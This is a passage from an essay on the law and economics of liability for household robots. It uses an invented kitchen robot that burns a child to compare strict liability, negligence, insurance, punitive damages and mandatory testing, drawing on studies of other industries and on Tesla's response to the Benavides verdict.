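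Employer-style liability makes more sense for a restaurant than for a private owner, because a restaurant decides where the robot works, keeps guests away from it, profits from it and can insure against accidents. A restaurant would also have to pay if a human waiter burned a guest, and it seems odd to let it escape that liability by replacing the waiter with a machine. Courts or legislatures could therefore apply this rule to businesses and ordinary negligence law to private owners.

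### Cost, safer robots and careless owners

Companies object first to the cost. DIHK, the umbrella body of the German chambers of commerce, warns in *Product liability extended* that people will probably become more willing to sue under the new European rules. In January 2026 the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents Germany's states, drew attention to the financial burden on manufacturers, especially component makers, in *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*.

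These rules do not create the $400,000 loss, which the child's family now bears if nobody else pays. Rules that only ease proof may well increase spending on lawyers, because more claims become worth bringing and the parties still argue about defects. A rule that ignores defects would leave less to argue about in each case. The burden on small companies is a stronger objection. A start-up that had sold 1,000 robots might go years without an injury, but a single $400,000 injury would cost it $400 for every robot sold, and insurers would have little data to price its risk.

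The second objection is that strict rules may discourage the use of robots that are safer than people. In the earlier comparison, robots injured two people a year while doing work in which human cooks would injure ten. A manufacturer liable for every injury would pay $800,000 a year and raise the robot's price to cover it. The ten burns caused by human cooks would cost $4 million, but no price would include that cost. A family comparing prices might therefore choose to cook by hand, even though it is more dangerous.

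This is a serious problem in principle, but few people would decide against buying a $20,000 robot because of an extra $80 a year. The objection is stronger if robots become cheap or if the rule also covers accidents in which the robot obeyed. Over five years, an annual charge of $200 would add more than a fifth to the price of a $4,900 robot. A legislature could limit awards or subsidize the insurance while robots are new, though with a subsidy taxpayers would pay part of the cost of the burns.

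Owners may also take less care if a company or an insurer always pays. Abraham and Rabin can largely disregard this problem because the passenger in a driverless car has no part in driving it. But the owner of a kitchen robot can still prevent accidents, and in version B the owner could have done so by glancing at the bench.

The threat of a lawsuit may have little effect on how people handle visible dangers, since most would keep a friend's child away from a hot pan anyway. It could have more effect on dull precautions, such as installing an update or leaving a safety function switched on. An insurer has some influence here that a court lacks, because it could charge more to owners who switch the function off. It could identify them from the robot's log, but owners would have to be willing to share a record of everything they say in their kitchens.

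## Whether liability makes firms test for misreadings

An integrator decides how much to test its robot before the robot has burned anyone. In the standard economic model, it makes this decision by comparing costs. It adds care until the next dollar it spends would save less than a dollar of expected liability, which is the average amount it expects to pay to injured people. If it will have to pay for every injury its robots cause, it stops at the level of care that is cheapest for everyone taken together, because it then bears both the cost of the care and the cost of the injuries. In symbols, it chooses its spending on care, x, to minimize

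x + p(x) × L

where p(x) is the number of accidents it expects at that level of care and L is the loss from each one.

The same reasoning applies to robustness testing, which means checking before and after sale whether the robot still acts correctly when the wording, the scene or other conditions change. Suppose the integrator of the invented fleet can pay for rounds of testing, in which its staff try new wordings in a mock kitchen and retrain the model on the ones it misreads. Before any testing, burns cost $800,000 a year. Each round costs $60,000 a year and prevents 30% of the burns that remain.

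| Round | Firm's saving if it pays for every burn | Firm's saving if it pays for 40% of losses | Yearly loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $240,000 | $96,000 | $560,000 |
| 2 | $168,000 | $67,000 | $392,000 |
| 3 | $118,000 | $47,000 | $274,000 |
| 4 | $82,000 | $33,000 | $192,000 |
| 5 | $58,000 | $23,000 | $134,000 |

A firm that pays for every burn runs four rounds of testing, because a fifth would cost more than it saves. A firm that pays for only 40% of the losses stops after two rounds. It spends $120,000 less on testing, but burns cost families $200,000 more a year.

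### Negligence and strict liability compared

In theory, negligence and strict liability lead to the same amount of testing. Suppose courts treat four rounds of testing as reasonable care. Under negligence, a firm that runs four rounds spends $240,000 and owes nothing for the burns that remain. If it ran only two, it would save $120,000 but could owe $392,000 for burns, so it runs four. Under strict liability, it also runs four but pays $192,000 for the remaining burns.

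The two rules affect sales differently. Under strict liability, the price of each robot includes about $19 a year for those remaining burns. Under negligence, the burned families bear that cost, so robots are slightly too cheap and people buy slightly too many, though the difference hardly matters for a $20,000 robot.

The liability rule's effect on precautions that a court cannot check matters more. *Liability for robots II* (Guerra, Parisi and Pi, 2021) draws on a theorem by the economist Steven Shavell that a party that can escape liability by meeting a standard of care has no reason to take precautions the standard leaves out. Only the party that still has to pay when everyone has been careful has a reason to take them. Much of the work of finding misreadings is hard for a court to check. The court can count the rounds of testing, but it can hardly tell whether the engineers chose difficult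 phrases or easy ones. A firm that tests only easy phrases may therefore escape liability under negligence, but under strict liability it has to pay for any burns that result from the misreadings it missed. This seems the best economic argument for strict liability in misreading cases.

To find a firm negligent for not inventing a safer model, a court would also have to know what the research would have cost and achieved, and the firm knows far more about that than any judge. Strict liability avoids this problem because the firm pays for burns whether or not it was negligent, so it gains from any invention that prevents them.

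However, more liability encourages only some kinds of research. *Punishing Robots* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) uses a simple model to show that more liability encourages a firm to develop technology safer than what it sells now and discourages it from developing anything riskier. An established robot company would therefore have more reason to work on a model that asks for clarification when a request is vague. A start-up has no existing product, so any robot it develops adds risk, and more liability makes the whole project less attractive.

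### A rule designed for robots

Guerra, Parisi and Pi propose a rule called "manufacturer residual liability". A careless user pays for the accident, and a careless victim bears the loss. If both were careless, ordinary negligence rules apply. If neither was, the manufacturer pays, whether or not the robot had a defect.

Their model adds up the costs to everyone as

(w × z ÷ r) × p × L + w × x + z × y + r

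Here w is how much the user operates the robot, and z is how much other people do things that expose them to it. The user takes care x and the other people take care y, p is the probability of an accident given that care, and L is the loss. The manufacturer's investment, including research, is r. It appears on its own at the end instead of being multiplied by use because a safer algorithm, once developed, keeps working on every robot.

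A manufacturer that pays for all the accidents keeps investing in research until the last dollar prevents a dollar of injuries. If doubling the investment always halves the expected loss, the manufacturer stops when the two are equal. For example, if $200,000 of research left $800,000 of burns, the firm would do better to spend $400,000, which would cut the burns to $400,000 and the total from $1 million to $800,000. The equality depends on that assumption, and real research seldom reduces losses so smoothly.

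Guerra and colleagues also argue that safer robots would become cheaper, since each robot's price would include its expected liability. Buyers would then choose safe robots without knowing anything about safety. This would be valuable for misreadings, because buyers can't tell in a shop which phrases a robot will misread.

A careful user would owe nothing under this rule, and so might use the robot too much. The proposed remedy is to have the robot record its use and the manufacturer charge for that use. In the invented fleet, the charge would be 4 cents for each hot object.

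In version A of the pan case, the owner was not careless, so the manufacturer would pay without any argument about alternative designs. In version C, the owner would probably owe the whole $400,000 and the manufacturer nothing, even if it knew that half its customers switched off the safety function. The outcome in version B would depend entirely on whether a court thought the vague order was careless.

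This all-or-nothing result does little harm in the model, because every user takes proper care to avoid liability and the manufacturer pays for all the remaining accidents. But real owners forget things, and if courts blamed careless owners for half of the burns, the manufacturer would pay for only half and would invest too little. The proposal also treats the manufacturer as a single company, so it does not settle how the developer and the integrator should share the cost.

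### Unpaid losses and punitive damages

Firms rarely pay for every injury. Some families do not sue, some cannot prove what happened, and some settle for much less than their loss. Suppose again that only 40% of losses lead to payment. The spoken confirmation discussed earlier would still prevent $600,000 of injuries a year, but it would save the firm only $240,000. That is less than the $422,000 it costs, so the firm leaves it out.

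More than half of that cost is users' time, which the firm does not pay for directly. The calculation assumes that the firm still counts it because a robot that keeps interrupting people is harder to sell. A firm that counted only its own $200,000 of engineering and upkeep would also add the question.

When firms pay for too little of the harm they cause, they first drop the precautions with the smallest net benefit. A firm gains from adding confirmation only if at least 70% of losses lead to payment. The height rule costs $250,000 and prevents $720,000 of burns, so the firm gains from it if more than 35% of losses lead to payment. At 40%, the firm would adopt the height rule but not confirmation.

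Courts could restore the missing incentive by raising damages. If 40% of losses lead to payment, the families who do collect should receive 2.5 times their loss (1 ÷ 0.4). The burned child would receive $1 million instead of $400,000, with the extra $600,000 accounting for injuries for which nobody collected. Confirmation would then save the firm $600,000 a year again. Making firms pay for uncollected losses is the main economic justification for punitive damages.

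Juries award punitive damages for conduct they find especially blameworthy, whereas in the economic theory the purpose is to make up for harm that a company escapes paying for. Either approach supports punitive damages against a company that hides its test results, since hiding them is blameworthy and also makes victims less likely to collect. But if a company's shocking conduct always leads to a successful lawsuit, under the economic theory it should pay only for the harm. In *Benavides*, the jury's $200 million in punitive damages raised Tesla's payment to 5.7 times its share of the compensation. Under the economic theory, that multiple would be correct if Tesla normally paid for about 18% of the harm it caused, but the jurors did not have to estimate that percentage.

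A wrong estimate can make the firm pay too much. For example, larger awards might persuade more families to sue. If the share of losses that lead to payment rose to 60% and courts kept multiplying by 2.5, the firm would pay $1.50 for every dollar of injury. It might then add precautions that cost more than they save, or stop selling kitchen robots.

### Causation, secrecy and bankruptcy

Losses go unpaid partly because civil courts usually treat causation as all or nothing. If 100 families sue over burns, and the evidence in each case makes it 45% likely that a misreading was to blame, every family loses, although misreadings probably caused about 45 of the burns. At 55%, every family wins, and the firm pays for about 45 burns it did not cause. A firm that wins when evidence is missing has little reason to keep a detailed log. The best remedy is for courts to resolve the doubt against a firm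 that should have kept a log and did not, as English judges sometimes do.

Better evidence does not help when the robot was not legally defective. *Liability for robots I* (Guerra, Parisi and Pi, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car whose software has no information that teenagers use a certain street for drag racing, and calls this a design limitation. No court would expect a manufacturer to program in every such fact, but more research might produce cars that learn about dangerous places and share the information. A household robot that has no record of a family's private name for a shelf could have much the same limitation. Residual liability would make the manufacturer pay for accidents that result from such limitations.

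Confidential settlements, such as those Tesla has reached since *Benavides*, are a different obstacle. Each payment still gives Tesla a reason to make its cars safer, but rival companies, buyers and insurers learn little about what went wrong. A legislature could require companies to report injuries to a public database while letting them keep settlement amounts private.

There is some evidence that public information affects how firms respond to lawsuits. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* combines data on lawsuits and new products from leading medical device firms. After a lawsuit, the defendant and other firms selling the same category of device introduced fewer new products. Firms in other categories did not react, and patenting did not slow. The public availability of adverse event reports was one of two features of regulation that affected these results. The study only counts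 products, so it does not show whether the products firms did not introduce would have been dangerous or useful.

A firm that is too small to pay for the harm it causes has less reason to be careful. If a robot burns someone and the damages are $400,000, a start-up with $100,000 in assets can pay only a quarter of them. Punitive damages add no deterrent if ordinary damages would already bankrupt the company. The usual remedy is to require firms to buy insurance before they sell robots. Victims can then collect, but whether a firm tests its robots depends on how the insurer sets the premium.

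### Insurance and the price of testing

Suppose an insurer covers all of the integrator's liability for $80 a robot, however much testing the integrator does. The first round of testing costs the integrator $60,000 and prevents $240,000 in burn claims, but the insurer keeps all of that saving. Full insurance at a flat price can therefore remove the incentive to test that liability was supposed to create.

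Insurers have two standard ways to restore a firm's incentive to test. One is a deductible, the part of each loss that the customer pays. With a deductible of $100,000 per burn, the firm bears a quarter of the loss, and the first round of testing saves the firm $60,000, exactly what the testing costs. The other is to charge less for safer robots, which the insurer could identify by testing each model on the same reworded instructions or by counting near misses in the robots' logs.

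The insurance market has not developed far enough to do this routinely. Galasso and Luo expected that insurance for AI might be underdeveloped or missing in the technology's early years. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses for businesses' general liability policies that let insurers exclude injuries arising from generative AI. The clauses define generative AI broadly, as systems that learn from data and create content or responses. A planner that writes out its steps as text seems to fit that definition, but it is less clear whether a vision-language-action model does, since it produces only movements.

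In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering insurance through Lloyd's of London for losses that occur when an AI system performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. This kind of policy requires testing, so a similar one for household robots would give integrators a direct reason to measure how often the robots misread instructions.

An insurance exclusion leaves a large integrator to pay for burns itself, which gives it a strong reason to prevent them, but a start-up may close after its first serious claim and leave the family without compensation.

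### Test records as evidence

Testing also creates records, and an injured family's lawyers can demand them during discovery, the stage before an American trial when each side must hand over relevant evidence. Suppose the integrator's tests show that one common phrase sometimes sends hot pans to the bench. Retraining the model to prevent this would cost $500,000 a year and prevent $300,000 a year in burns, so under the risk-utility test the integrator can leave the model as it is. But jurors who read the test report may conclude that the company knew children would be burned and sold the robot anyway, and award punitive damages. A company that never ran the test has no report to hand over. In *Benavides*, Tesla's own record of the driver's repeated lockouts became part of the case against it.

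Not testing is risky for a company because ignorance is a weak defence. An expert can run the public rewording test on the robot after the accident, and the company would then face the same failure rate with no evidence that it had tried to reduce it. If the company had tested the robot and repaired what it found, the records would help to show that it took care. Federal courts in the United States also generally bar the use of a later repair as proof of an earlier defect, so a company can correct a misreading after an accident without giving the family that proof. The rule does not cover tests from before the accident.

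The problem is therefore mostly limited to faults that a company finds and decides not to fix. Some of those decisions are reasonable, but a company that expects jurors to punish them may still prefer not to look for faults.

*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) examines a proposal for legislators to give AI companies immunity from lawsuits if they accept independent audits and disclose their practices. Test records could then not be used against them in court. But immunity would also remove the financial reason to fix the faults an audit uncovered, unless the company had to fix them to keep its immunity. The burned child would also have no claim. Haykel also discusses funds that compensate victims without assigning blame, and calls for more work on combining the approaches. A combination seems essential in the pan case, because audits would not cover the child's hospital bill.

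### What studies of other industries found

Research on other industries suggests how firms respond to liability, though none of the studies below measured testing. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared liability costs and research spending across large American manufacturers in the early 1980s. Liability raised research spending relative to firm size when liability costs were low or moderate, by 15% at the average cost, but lowered it when they were very high. The effect was stronger for research on products than for research on manufacturing processes, which suggests that firms were trying to design safer products.

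These results fit the economic model, but they come from comparing different firms over a few years. Companies that make complicated, hazardous products may have both high insurance costs and large research budgets, so the correlation may overstate the effect of liability.

A user's liability can also influence what manufacturers develop. Galasso and Luo describe their earlier study of American states that limited what patients could recover from doctors for pain and suffering. Between 1985 and 2005, these limits were associated with a 15% fall in medical device patents, with the largest fall in the fields where patients sued most often. The likely reason is that doctors with less to fear from lawsuits bought fewer devices that help prevent mistakes. Similarly, robot owners who could be liable for a burn would be more willing to pay for a robot that asks before it puts down a hot pan.

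The most worrying evidence comes from medical implants. Vitek, a leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after widespread problems with its products. Patients then sued DuPont, a large chemical company that had supplied a raw material. DuPont won every case, but the litigation took ten years and cost more than $40 million, compared with the few thousand dollars in revenue it had received from the implants. Many suppliers stopped selling materials to implant makers.

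Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, measured the consequences by comparing patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, the two types at the centre of the lawsuits. The two groups followed similar trends until 1990, after which implant patenting fell by 36% relative to the other devices. American firms' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign firms, which could more easily buy from foreign suppliers. This makes a loss of interest among patients an unlikely explanation. The suppliers' own research on polymers did not suffer.

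In 1998, Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants, and implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate the cost of the lost devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, but they do not weigh this against the injuries that unsafe devices might have caused.

They name AI and robotics as fields where the same thing could happen, and the situations are very similar. A developer that sells a general-purpose model to a small robot company earns little from the sale but may be the only defendant able to pay, so it may decide not to supply models for kitchen robots at all. Google DeepMind's ban on safety-critical uses could be an early sign of this, although companies have other reasons for such terms. However, copying the 1998 exemption for misreadings would be a mistake, because the model itself selects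 the bench, whereas DuPont had no control over the shape of a jaw implant. Exempting developers would give the companies best able to train a model to interpret "hob" correctly less reason to do so.

The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 barred most claims against the makers of aircraft that had fewer than 20 seats and were more than 18 years old. Lawsuits against a typical manufacturer fell from a peak of 900 a year in the early 1980s to 80 in 2001. Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, followed a sample of 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003 and compared older aircraft with those still covered by liability. When owners and pilots lost the right to sue, the probability of an accident fell by about 11%. Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013) gives 13.6% for the final, published study.

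The result holds up fairly well. A second comparison, using only aircraft that turned 18 after the law took effect, also showed a fall of between 11% and 12%. When Helland and Tabarrok pretended that the law had passed in 1987, the effect disappeared. A narrower comparison of aircraft aged 17 and 19 also showed a fall, but it could have been due to chance.

The manufacturers had built these aircraft at least 18 years earlier and could no longer change the design, so the study isolates the behaviour of owners and pilots. They retired old aircraft sooner, flew much less at night, and took more precautions such as filing flight plans. This doesn't show that liability makes products more dangerous. The finding is most relevant to version C, where the owner could have left the safety function on. The effect would probably be weaker there, because a pilot who loses the right to sue bears the cost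 of their own injuries, whereas the robot's owner put someone else's child at risk.

Polinsky and Shavell (2010) doubt that product liability is worth its cost for many widely sold products. They argue that lawsuits add little where buyers and regulators already push firms towards safety, and that getting one dollar to a victim takes more than a dollar in legal expenses on average. If the invented fleet's victims collected 40% of their losses, or $320,000 a year, legal expenses would be at least another $320,000. But the argument is weaker for household robots than for most products, because buyers cannot compare misreading rates and no safety standard yet requires firms to test for misreadings.

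### What changed in Tesla's cars after the verdict

Tesla is a useful test of whether a large damages award changes a product. The company has changed the names of its driver-assistance systems and the features it includes in new cars since the *Benavides* verdict in August 2025, but the timing suggests it did so mainly because of regulators.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) filed accusations against Tesla over the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" in November 2023, almost two years before the verdict. In December 2025 it ruled that "Autopilot" was misleading and gave Tesla 60 days to act. The DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) reports that Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and so avoided a 30-day suspension of its licences.

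By January 2026, Tesla had stopped offering Autopilot on new cars in the United States. InsideEVs' *Now We Know Why Tesla Killed Autopilot* says Tesla did this by removing Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, and attributes the decision at least partly to the DMV. Electrek (2026) also points to a commercial motive, calling the change a "convenient" pivot to Full Self-Driving, for which drivers pay extra.

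Tesla later made a similar change in Europe, renaming Full Self-Driving "Tesla Assisted Driving" in October 2026 after Germany objected that the old name was misleading, according to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*. Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) describes the new name as meant to help secure approval for the system. In the United States, where Tesla lost the lawsuit, the system is still called Full Self-Driving (Supervised).

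The plaintiffs in *Benavides* had complained about the roads on which Autopilot worked, the way it monitored drivers, and its failure to brake. Renaming the system addresses none of these complaints. A new car without Autosteer cannot steer itself down an unsuitable road, but a driver who pays for Full Self-Driving gets a system that works on more kinds of road. Tesla made its best-known change to driver monitoring before the verdict, in December 2023, when it recalled about two million cars in the United States to add warnings and controls after an investigation by the federal road safety regulator.

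Lawsuits may still have contributed. In May 2025, Judge Chhabria had let another family sue over the name "Autopilot", so keeping it could have become expensive. The settlements since the verdict suggest that the award changed how Tesla handles lawsuits, whether or not it changed the engineering. But the DMV set a deadline and a known penalty, while the verdict came more than six years after the crash, and Tesla is still appealing. A robot company that replaces its model every few weeks would have sold many versions before a jury ruled on the first.

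### Liability alongside mandatory testing

A legislature could require every household robot to pass a test for misreadings before sale. Galasso and Luo compare this kind of system to the approval of drugs and medical devices, where a federal agency sets safety standards in advance. Firms would face less uncertainty than when they wait for a jury, and the test would apply equally to a start-up with no money to pay damages. The National Academies' *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994) raises the possibility that direct regulation would serve innovation better than lawsuits.

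A fixed test also has weaknesses. A developer could train its model on the 4,092 published rewordings and pass easily, yet its robot could still misread the phrases that a particular family used. The testing laboratory would need to keep some of its phrases secret, change them often, and decide which software updates require a new test. A pass mark also gives a firm no reason to do better than the minimum. An article in the magazine Regulation (2012) points out that the right level of safety rises as safer designs become cheaper, so a standard can soon be out of date.

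Each method can make up for the other's gaps. In the testing example, a firm that paid for 40% of the losses it caused ran only two rounds. If the law required a third, the firm would spend another $60,000 and prevent $118,000 of burns. Suppose its engineers then thought of a $20,000 change that no test required but that would prevent another $58,000 of burns. Even at 40% liability, the change would save the firm about $23,000 in damages, so the firm would make it even if the regulator didn't know the change was possible.

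Mandatory testing would also remove some of the obstacles to liability. A common test would give insurers a score to base premiums on. If the law also required a log, families could more easily prove what the robot did. Companies could no longer avoid damaging records by choosing not to test, and their competitors would all have such records too. Guerra and colleagues see a further use for inspections when the manufacturer has gone out of business and lawsuits no longer deter it. An inspector could withdraw an old robot's certificate so that its owner had to stop using it.

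These benefits depend on keeping firms liable after a robot passes. Guerra and colleagues report that federal safety approval has largely protected makers of aircraft autopilots from lawsuits, and the airlines pay for accidents instead. This is tolerable in aviation because airlines have money and employ trained pilots who must take over when the autopilot fails. A household has neither that money nor a trained operator. If a certificate protected the integrator in the same way, the burned child's family would be left with a claim against the friend who owned the robot.
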